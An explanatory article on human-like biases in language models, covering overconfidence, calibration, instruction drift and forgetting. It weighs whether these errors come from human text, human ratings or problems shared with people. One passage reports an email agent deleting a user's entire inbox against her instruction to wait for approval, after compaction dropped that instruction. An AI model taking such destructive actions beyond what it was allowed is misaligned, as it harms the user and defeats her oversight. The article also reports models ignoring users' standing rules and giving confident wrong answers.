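# Human-like biases in language models: overconfidence, drift and forgetting over long conversations

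## How people and language models judge, remember and converse

Large language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, after training on a very large body of human writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The models' mistakes often resemble people's. They produce false statements in a confident tone, fail to use information a user gave them earlier, and in experiments reproduce some of the judgment errors that psychologists have documented in people. Researchers disagree about why. The cause matters in practice because a remedy that works on people, such as a reminder or a warning against overconfidence, may do nothing for a model whose errors have other causes.

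*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from a conversation in which a model makes two of these mistakes. The user's opening message sets a rule that each reply must begin with the letter r and stay under 200 words. The user then asks whether Cleopatra belonged to an Egyptian lineage, and the model replies, "Regarding your query, yes, Cleopatra was indeed an Egyptian pharaoh". The reply follows the rule and expresses no doubt, but it gets her lineage wrong. Cleopatra ruled Egypt, but she came from the Ptolemies, and historians broadly agree that her ancestry was mostly Macedonian Greek. Later, although the rule still applies, the model begins its reply to the fourth request, for a charity's fund-raising email, with "Subject", and its reply to the tenth, for a description of a pottery kit, with "Introducing".

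The model in that conversation was Mistral 7B, which is small and weak by the standards of 2026, and a rule about initial letters is artificial. But ordinary users also set standing rules. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone planning a children's film festival who asks at the start never to hear about films rated 15 or 18. Other models also break such rules as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a single instruction in the first message and continued each conversation for 50 turns. The share of replies that followed the instruction fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last, and by no more than 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

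### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around it picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 200-word reply takes a few hundred of these steps.

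The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model that has learned the distribution of language in its training text. Post-training then uses example conversations, ratings from people and graded tasks to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. After that the weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation does not change them.

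Unless the assistant can search the web or consult a document, its information about Cleopatra is all in its weights. Relying on weights alone can lead to wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. A model can learn what a birthday looks like from many texts, but very few of them can contain Kalai's.

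Attention connects the conversation to the next token. At each position the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each token up to that point a key and a value. It compares the query *q* with every key *k*, and the comparison sets how much weight token *j* receives:

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The model adds up the values in proportion to these weights, passes the sum on, and repeats the operation over many successive layers. In the standard design, the model can access every earlier token in one step, however far back it is. But the weights always sum to one, so in a longer text more tokens share the same total. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) recounts a 2024 suggestion by Li and colleagues that an opening instruction loses influence for this kind of reason as the conversation grows.

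### What stays in front of the model

A model's context window is the text it can read at one time, including the conversation so far. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the text the model was trained on, and gives its size as up to a million tokens for current models. The comparison to human working memory is loose, since Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, put the capacity of people's visual working memory at about three simple objects.

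A model also retains nothing between messages. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", so either the developer's program or OpenAI's own service has to supply the earlier messages again with every new one. When Mistral 7B described the pottery kit, its input was about 2,369 tokens long, with the rule about the letter r at the top, word for word. The user could have waited a month before making this tenth request without changing the input. Anthropic warns, however, that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot".

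A model doesn't always have the whole conversation available. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace the earlier part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Some models also write out their reasoning before they reply. On older Claude models, the software removes that reasoning from later turns, so the model has its previous answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

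Compaction caused a well-known accident in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had set OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer, to go through her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it deleted her entire inbox, according to her post, which Fortune (2026) reported. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and "it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a message that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. By Yue's account, her instruction was no longer in the model's input, whereas the rule about the letter r still was, although the two failures look the same to a user.

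### Bias and forgetting in people

In psychology, a bias is a systematic error. Judgments repeatedly depart in the same direction from some standard, such as the facts or the rules of probability. Showing bias therefore takes more than one wrong answer, though several hundred answers, each with a degree of confidence attached, might be enough.

The study of forgetting goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s learned lists of meaningless syllables (TET, WEZ, HUR) until he could recite them perfectly, then tested himself after various delays. Woodman and Polyn report that he forgot about half of a list within an hour. After two days he still remembered about a fifth, and after twenty days about the same amount. Later work found that people recall the first and last items of a list best, a pattern psychologists plot as the serial position curve.

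*Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a recent review, describes the classical explanations of forgetting. According to decay theory, a memory trace weakens without rehearsal. Interference theory holds that memories interfere with each other, as when an old telephone number keeps coming to mind in place of the new one. According to retrieval failure theory, the memory survives but the available cues do not match those present at learning, and it may come back when the right cue appears.

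The idea that memories decay, which is the natural reading of Ebbinghaus's results, has lost support. Woodman and Polyn conclude that long-term memories do not appear to decay, and Ecker and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting*, drew on computer models of memory to argue that even short-term forgetting comes from interference. However, *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* describes a continuing dispute over whether memories degrade in storage or fail at retrieval, and its own evidence, from patterns of connection in the brain, favours degradation in storage.

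People remember the gist of things after they have forgotten the wording. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* explains this with a theory that people store separate records of surface detail and meaning at the same time, and lose access to the detail sooner. Someone who read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" may later accept "maple" as one of them, because they remember only that the list named some trees. People also forget most of what is said in conversation. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports an experiment with 60 conversations that averaged about 1,000 words each. Speakers later recalled 30% of the ideas accurately, the people they had addressed recalled 23%, and overhearers recalled 12%. Only about 4% of what participants produced was inaccurate.

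Memory decay has no counterpart in a language model within a conversation, since a sentence from the first message consists of the same tokens at the tenth turn as at the second. Keeping the gist but losing the wording fairly closely resembles compaction, where a summary replaces the text and may, as Yue found, leave out the part that mattered. When the whole transcript is present, interference and failed retrieval are more plausible parallels, because many passages compete for attention.

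Even failed retrieval is a poor explanation for the lapse over the letter r. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models from that year a standing rule and let the conversation move on. Whenever a reply broke the rule, they went back to a copy of the conversation from just before that reply and asked the model to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion is similar without it (27 of 32). The nearest human case may be a person who means to post a letter and walks past the postbox, but who would have remembered the letter if asked about it. Theories of how people forget lists of syllables do little to explain that kind of lapse, even in people.

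### Measuring confidence

The Cleopatra answer sounds certain, but tone is hard to measure, so researchers use two other quantities. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a person or model reports, in words or as a number. Token confidence, which only models have, is the probability a model assigns internally to the answer it gives.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, show how to read it off. They asked models for the latitude of a town, such as Ban Pa Sak, with two options, *a* and *b*, and required an answer beginning "My answer is:". At the next position the model has a score *x* for each letter, and the confidence in option *i* is

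confidenceᵢ = exp(xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how extreme the resulting confidence is. Suppose the score for *b* exceeds the score for *a* by 3.3. With τ at 1, the model's confidence in *b* is 96%, and with τ at 3.3 it is 73%. Kumaran and colleagues chose 3.3 for their main model, Gemma 3 12B, because that value brought confidence closest to actual accuracy. Token confidence therefore depends partly on the experimenter's correction, so figures from different studies should be compared with care. The experimenter can measure token confidence without leaving the model any record of the measurement, which is a major advantage over any measure available with people.

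The two measures can differ. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest that its probability was spread over many dates, but each reply gave only a date, with no sign of uncertainty.

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave several sets of questions to eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a probability with each answer. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

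Because overconfidence in one place can cancel underconfidence in another, researchers also compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps according to how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *N* is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin *m*. Ten answers in two bins are enough to show the difference.

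| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |

Mean confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so overconfidence is a mild 5 points. The two bins each hold half the answers and have gaps of 30 and 20 points, so the ECE is 25 points. These confidence figures would mislead a user, because the answers with higher confidence are right less often, and the user could not see this from the overconfidence score alone. Ten answers are far too few in practice. With five answers in a bin, accuracy can only move in steps of 20 points, so even a perfectly calibrated source that gave 90% each time would show a gap.

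Psychologists also use "overconfidence" in wider senses. In 2008 Don Moore, who also took part in the study by Michael and colleagues, and Paul Healy distinguished three things that earlier research had often conflated. Overestimation is rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student expects eight right answers out of ten and gets six. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others, as when a student is sure of having beaten most of the class but finishes in the bottom half. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, as when a student gives ranges of dates, claims to be 90% sure of each, and finds that half of them miss the true date. People can show one kind without another. On very hard tests, they tend to overestimate their own score while ranking themselves below others. Mean confidence minus accuracy, taken question by question, mixes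 overestimation with overprecision, because being 90% sure of a wrong answer is an instance of both. It doesn't measure overplacement, which requires a comparison with other people.

### What "human-like" can mean

Calling a model's error human-like may mean only that people make the same error. Many people would call Cleopatra Egyptian, and many would forget about the letter r after ten exchanges. A stronger claim is that the error grows and shrinks under the same conditions in models and people, as overconfidence does if it increases as tasks get harder for both. An even stronger claim is that the error has the same cause in both.

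Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. A single measurement of people and one of models can show a shared error. To show a shared pattern, an experimenter has to vary the conditions for both. Showing a shared cause takes a further step, such as changing the suspected cause and checking whether the error changes with it. In the letter r example, a person who broke the rule at the tenth request would probably have had no transcript to consult, whereas the model had the rule in its input, so the same error very likely had different causes.

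There are three competing explanations for the similarity between human and model errors, though each might hold for some errors and not others. The first is that models pick up human errors from the text people wrote and the ratings people gave during post-training. The second is that people and models face the same problems, with scarce, noisy information and limited means of handling it, and that any system in that position will tend to go wrong in similar ways. The third is that the similarity is superficial, and the errors come from features of the machine that have no counterpart in a person, such as tokens, attention and training for high scores.

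## The view that models learn human biases from people

Because language models train on people's writing and ratings, they could pick up people's tastes and errors of judgment without anyone intending it. The best argument for this view is that models share specific biases with people, such as preferring sure gains or accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. A program could go wrong in many other ways, so it would be an odd coincidence if models had developed these same biases for reasons unrelated to people.

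### Two routes from people to models

Suppose a question appears in 100 places in the training text, and the writer gives the same wrong answer in 70 of them. Pretraining penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%. Software that always picks the most probable token will produce the wrong answer every time, so a model can be more consistently biased than the people it learned from.

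Most questions users ask do not appear in the training text, so to inherit human biases, a model must also learn habits that carry over to new cases. This is plausible. In the framing effect, for example, people respond better to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with an equivalent "10% mortality rate". If writers describe survival figures in approving words and mortality figures in worried ones, a model that learns which words go together will learn the framing effect too, and may apply it to a treatment that no one has written about.

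The other route is post-training on ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and choose one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score *R*, by minimising

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The assistant then practises on many messages, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. If raters choose the assured reply a little more often than its accuracy deserves, the reward model will tend to give credit for assurance, and training will push every reply in that direction. The raters don't have to be overconfident about anything themselves. They only have to like confident answers, so what the model acquires by this route may be a response to a human bias and not a copy of one.

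The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists both routes as causes of cognitive bias in models, along with a third cause unrelated to people. In the standard design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which creates preferences about order regardless of what the training text contains.

### Early tests on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a participant in classic psychology experiments. They gave it twelve vignettes, the short scenarios psychologists use to bring out errors of judgment. In one, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the participant must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People often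 choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. Across the twelve vignettes, it answered six correctly and made mistakes common among people on the other six.

Small changes to the vignettes produced much stranger mistakes. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, and GPT-3 put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. Binz and Schulz suspected that many of the original vignettes were in the model's training data, and concluded that the vignettes alone could not show that it thought like a person. In choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that GPT-3 resembled people only in some ways. The model showed priming and several effects related to the size of numbers, but not anchoring, which is the influence of an irrelevant number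 on a later estimate.

This is evidence for the weakest kind of human-likeness, in which models make the same error as people in some of the same situations. It does little to explain how models acquired the error.

### Which stage of training the biases come from

One way to find out is to test a model before and after post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did this for several biases, including the certainty effect. People offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000 tend to take the first, which is worth more on average ($800 against $750). When both chances are multiplied by four, many people switch to the $3,000, which is now certain, even though the $4,000 option is still worth more on average ($3,200 against $3,000). The study also measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, by comparing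 arguments about real things, such as diamonds, with arguments about made-up ones, such as "zint" and "thade".

The bias score is the share of answers that go the expected way when the trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in people. The table gives scores before and after post-training. The last row comes from a later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025).

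| Model family | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

Post-training may create the biases, or it may only teach the model to answer questions in a way that reveals biases it already had. A score near zero can mean that a model is not responding to the question at all, rather than that it has no bias. In a related test with three products to choose from, the pretrained GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately also showed more belief bias.

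To separate these possibilities, the 2025 study swapped instruction data between models. T5 and OLMo each come with a collection of example instructions and answers, Flan for T5 and Tulu-2 for OLMo. The researchers trained each pretrained model on both collections, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. They then scored each resulting model on 32 biases and compared the profiles. Similar profiles among models trained on the same collection would suggest that the instruction data produced the biases, while similar profiles among models with the same pretrained base would suggest that the biases were there before.

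The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The score measures how well a grouping fits, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chance variation between runs changed the size of many biases, but averaging over the three seeds recovered much of the original pattern. The same result appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

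This result gives the inheritance view some support but does not settle it. A silhouette of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size as well as training data, so the experiment shows that much of the bias profile is in place before post-training, but not that human text put it there. Two of OLMo's three scores in the table also moved in the opposite direction to people's, which is hard to explain if models simply copy people. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that social stereotypes emerge early in pretraining and then level off.

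### Raters who prefer assured answers

The swap experiment used example answers, not ratings, so it did not test the second route. The evidence for that route is better, because researchers have examined each step of it.

On this view, overconfidence starts with the people who rate models' replies. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the preference data that developers use in post-training and found that people are biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive replies were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones, and that assertiveness distorted their judgment of whether a reply contained errors. A reply can benefit from this bias just by leaving out hedges such as "I'm not sure". When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to trivia questions,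 the participants relied on plain statements ("The answer is...") nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began by claiming certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Reward models show the same preference. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of replies that people had already ranked and added a line stating high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence. When the two replies differed only in that line, the models they tested consistently scored the more confident one higher, even when people had rejected the reply. The preference has persisted through several years of work on reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model on a standard ranking, and all five preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with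 a hedge in front. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Leng and colleagues compared models before and after training on ratings and found that stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale afterwards. The effect on calibration was mixed. With direct answers, calibration error rose on five of six question sets for Mistral 7B but fell on four of six for Llama 3 8B. On those four sets, Llama's accuracy rose by more than its calibration error fell, which suggests that Llama also grew more confident and that its better answers partly offset the added confidence.

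They also tested the suspected cause by changing the reward model. They trained it further to favour high confidence on replies that people had preferred and low confidence on those they had rejected, then used it to train the assistant. With the same prompts and an ordinary reward model, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 22.2 points on a set of common-sense questions. With the corrected reward model, the error was 12.1 points and accuracy was almost unchanged (77.5% and 77.1%). So the reward model's higher scores for confident replies are a cause of overconfidence in these assistants. They are probably not the only cause, since exam-style grading that rewards guessing also encourages overconfidence, even without human raters.

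### Looking for the bias inside the network

If a model has absorbed a bias as a general habit, its activations (the network's internal numbers) might carry some trace of it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a trace. It sorted biases into four families: judgment (such as anchoring), information processing (such as a preference that flips when two products change places), social (such as falling back on stereotypes) and response (such as picking the first option listed). GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed all four to some degree. For example, they chose the first option in 77% to 79% of the questions testing response bias, where chance would give about 37%.

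For Llama and Qwen, the researchers then compared activations under paired prompts. One prompt encouraged a mental shortcut ("items listed first... may deserve closer consideration") and the other advised against it. The average difference in activations gives a direction *v* in activation space, and a simple classifier told the two conditions apart with 97.8% accuracy on average. In an earlier version of the test, only one of the prompts contained advice, and the researchers realised that their classifier was detecting the advice rather than the bias. The revised version reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the paired prompts still give opposite instructions in different words.

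Steering is a stronger test, since it changes the model's behaviour. It subtracts a multiple of the direction from the activations *h* as the model runs:

h′ = h − αv

This cut the bias score by 26% to 32%. It did almost no harm to Llama's other abilities, but in Qwen, correcting judgment biases lowered scores on other benchmarks by 19 percentage points. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction from one family worked about as well on another. Pushing the network in almost any direction seems to disrupt the biased answers somewhat, so these results only weakly support the idea that each bias has its own place inside the model.

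Huang and colleagues suggest that biases recur across models because of regularities in the training data. They use "bias" for behaviour that resembles human bias, but warn against reading too much into the word because they think the mechanisms differ fundamentally. In their account, models' biases come from statistical correlations in text, while people's come from shortcuts shaped by evolution and limited resources. Supporters of the inheritance view could easily miss this difference. If a model overweights sure gains because people's writing does, it makes the same error as people, perhaps in the same pattern, but from a different cause.

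### Could the model just remember the experiment?

The Linda problem has been in textbooks for decades, usually with an explanation of the common mistake. A model may therefore give either the well-known wrong answer or the right one without having any general tendency to misjudge probabilities. Researchers call this contamination, and it is a realistic concern. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

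Contamination gives little support to the rival explanations, because textbooks are also human writing. But it is a problem for the claim that models have absorbed the habit itself and would show it in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers usually respond by building new tests. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) gave models each experiment in its textbook form and in a matching form with invented content. The prompt named the experiment in half the trials and described an ordinary task in the other half. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, with rough human figures for comparison, where zero means no effect.

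| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a wrong majority | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of the conforming replies, the model stated the correct answer before agreeing with the group. That looks much more like acting out a known result than like a habit, although framing was stronger with invented content, so the model was not just repeating a memorised answer. Anchoring appeared only for invented quantities, where the anchor was the only information and using it was arguably sensible. The model never showed the sunk cost bias, which is the tendency to continue with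 a failing project because of what one has already spent on it, but the prompts stated outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

These results are a problem for the simple view that models inherit biases from ordinary writing, because a habit learned that way should appear whether or not anyone names the experiment. But except for those on conformity, the results come from a single model, with one scenario for each version of an experiment. Other new tests have found biases without naming the experiment. The 2025 swap study drew most of its biases from a benchmark with 200 scenarios for each bias, set in places like a semiconductor company. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used new scenarios written with psychologists, and the 45 models it tested answered in line with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

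How new a test has to be is partly a philosophical question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that people's performance on cognitive tests also depends heavily on what they have encountered before. A standard that ruled out every answer with some precedent in past experience would also rule out most human answers.

### What inheritance predicts

If models get their biases from people's writing and ratings, two models with the same design and the same tasks should have different biases when they learn from people with different biases. Neither of the other explanations predicts this difference, because the design and the tasks would be the same.

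The prediction is most distinctive where the literature may be wrong about people. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and λ is the ratio of the two weights. One large meta-analysis put λ at 1.96, but a reanalysis of the same data found only 1.07 for lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses. Even if most people are not loss averse, inheritance alone would lead us to expect that models are, because their training text discusses loss aversion so much.

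Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested a small version of this within the prompt. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B a description of a fictitious experiment in which people were either loss averse or keen on gains, then offered the models the same lotteries. Qwen's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.74 after the first description and about 0.94 after the second. GPT-4o's moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference. Real papers had a similar effect, even though they described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper and 1.79 after the abstract reporting a λ of 1.96. But in that part of the study the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect may come from that instruction.

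Prompting a model is also different from training it. To test the effect of pretraining directly, researchers would have to train one architecture from scratch on texts with different amounts of a given bias, then measure the bias in each model. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different texts for their 2025 study, but judged it too expensive.

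## The view that people and models share biases because they face the same problems

Retraining a model on different human texts is expensive, but researchers can also train a small model on no human text. Some researchers expect such a model to still show certain biases, because they think these errors arise from the problem a system has to solve, regardless of who or what taught it. If biases come only from people's writing and ratings, the model should have none of them.

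Biologists call this kind of similarity convergence. Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape because both swim fast, although one is a fish and the other a mammal. People and language models both have to judge from rough evidence how likely they are to be right, and both have to find one piece of information among many. If these problems produce the errors, the errors have the same cause in people and models, even if brains and attention layers work in completely different ways.

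### How noise produces the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is a good case for this view, because a few lines of algebra produce it. Suppose a person's average confidence depends on their accuracy like this:

confidence = 0.4 + 0.5 × accuracy

On questions the person gets right 50% of the time, confidence is 65%, which is 15 points too high. At 80% accuracy, confidence is also 80%. At 95% accuracy, confidence is only 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. The whole pattern comes from the 0.5, which makes confidence change half as much as accuracy.

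A careful person could end up with exactly this rule. Say they get 80% of questions right overall, and each question gives them a vague sense, *s*, of their chance of getting it right. This sense equals the true chance plus some random error. Without the error they should simply report *s*, and if *s* were pure noise they should ignore it and report 80% every time. In between, a sensible compromise is

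confidence = m + b(s − m), with b = V / (V + N)

where *m* is average accuracy, *V* is the variance of the true chance from question to question, and *N* is the variance of the random error. When *V* and *N* are equal, *b* is 0.5, and with *m* at 0.8 the formula becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × *s*. Over many questions of equal difficulty the random errors cancel out, which leaves the rule above.

This person is well calibrated by the usual test, because about 65% of the answers they give at 65% confidence are right. They look overconfident only when an experimenter who knows each question's difficulty picks out the hard ones.

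*Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* (Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget, 2014) found the same thing in a simulated decision-maker that made the best possible use of its evidence. It had to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting without knowing in advance how many were moving together. When none were, its accuracy was 50% by definition, but its confidence was always above 50% because it answered only once chance fluctuations had built up enough evidence for one side. Accuracy varied widely between the hardest and easiest trials, while average confidence hardly changed. Calibration was perfect when all the trials were pooled. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* derives the same effect for a motion task that monkeys performed.

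Noise can also enter later, when people turn a private judgment into a number. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, began with two findings that seemed to conflict. Researchers generally found underconfidence when they sorted judgments by the true probability of an event, but tended to find overconfidence when they sorted answers by stated confidence. Random error can produce both in the same data. Some answers reach 100% confidence only because an error pushed them up, so not all answers at that level are right.

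None of this requires vanity, which would be odd to attribute to a language model and doesn't fit people very well either. People who overestimate their scores on hard tests still rank themselves below others, and *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) reports that on easy tests people underestimate their scores and rank themselves above others. Noise can explain this pattern if people know even less about others' scores than about their own. Suppose people start by expecting everyone to score 80%, then move their estimates of their own scores halfway towards the truth and their estimates of others' scores a quarter of the way. On an easy test where everyone gets 95%, they will put themselves at 87.5% and others at about 84%. On a hard test where everyone gets 50%, they will put themselves at 65% and others at 72.5%.

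Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect in language models in the same way. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but affects confidence only through whatever imperfect signs of difficulty the model can use.

### An effect that almost any judge shows

Because the hard-easy effect arises so easily, finding it in both people and models is weak evidence of a deeper similarity. Some of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives an example with four measurements, which could be four tests. A person's true accuracy and confidence are both 75% on every test, but by luck they score 80% on two and 70% on the other two. They will look underconfident by five points on the lucky tests and overconfident by five on the unlucky ones, although their judgment is the same on all four.

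The confidence scale adds to the problem. For questions with two options, it usually runs from 50% to 100%, so random error can only lower confidence at the top of the scale and only raise it at the bottom. Juslin and colleagues corrected results from their own laboratory for both problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so there may be no real effect.

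Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect occurs. Across a series of tests, it appears whenever

r × SD(confidence) < SD(accuracy)

where SD is the standard deviation from test to test and *r* is the correlation between confidence and accuracy. Students who rush through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, entering numbers at random, have an *r* of zero and therefore always show the effect. So do people with perfect knowledge of their chances on each question, because luck still moves their scores up and down while their confidence stays put. Merkle also examined judges between these extremes, using error sizes estimated from real experiments. The effect disappeared only on tests where people were nearly certain about every question.

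Merkle concluded that the hard-easy effect cannot help researchers choose between theories of how people form confidence. The effect is equally unhelpful for choosing between theories of why models resemble people. People and models both show it, but it can arise without human influence, so it is poor evidence that models inherited it from people. It is also poor evidence that people and models form confidence in similar ways, since someone entering random numbers would show it too.

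### Overconfidence that noise leaves unexplained

The careful person in the example is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but neither on average. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average, so something else must contribute to their overconfidence.

The choice of questions may explain part of people's overconfidence. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, such as Rome being further north than New York. A rule of thumb that works for most pairs of cities ("Italy is warmer, so it must be further south") fails on this one, and people who are usually right to trust it will look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had selected with 35 from questions drawn at random from a natural group, such as all the world's countries. Average confidence was 73%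 in both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so nearly all the overconfidence was on the selected questions.

People were more overconfident on the selected questions than on the random ones, and not only because the selected questions were harder. When Juslin and colleagues compared hard sets of both kinds, each with 65% accuracy, overconfidence was ten points on the selected questions and five on the random ones. Question sets for language models can have the same problem. In one set that Michael and colleagues used, the models had to rate answers supplied by someone else, half of which were deliberately false.

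Harvey (1997) objected that people still show some overconfidence when the questions are better chosen. Harvey also thought that researchers who attributed overconfidence to random error were using the word for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The second point is fair. If a person reports 65% confidence because they can't tell how hard a question is, they have made no error of reasoning, whereas psychologists were interested in people who ignore evidence against their own answer.

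*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) offers a theory of the remaining overconfidence that could apply to both people and machines. In this theory, people are too certain because they neglect the many ways they could be wrong. Suppose an answer depends on ten facts, each with a 97% chance of being right. The whole answer then has a 74% chance of being right (0.97¹⁰). Someone who considers how only three of the facts could be wrong, and takes the rest for granted, will put the chance at 91%. Any system that can't list all its possible mistakes can make this error, and it will nearly always err towards overconfidence, because overlooking a possible mistake makes an answer seem more likely to be right.

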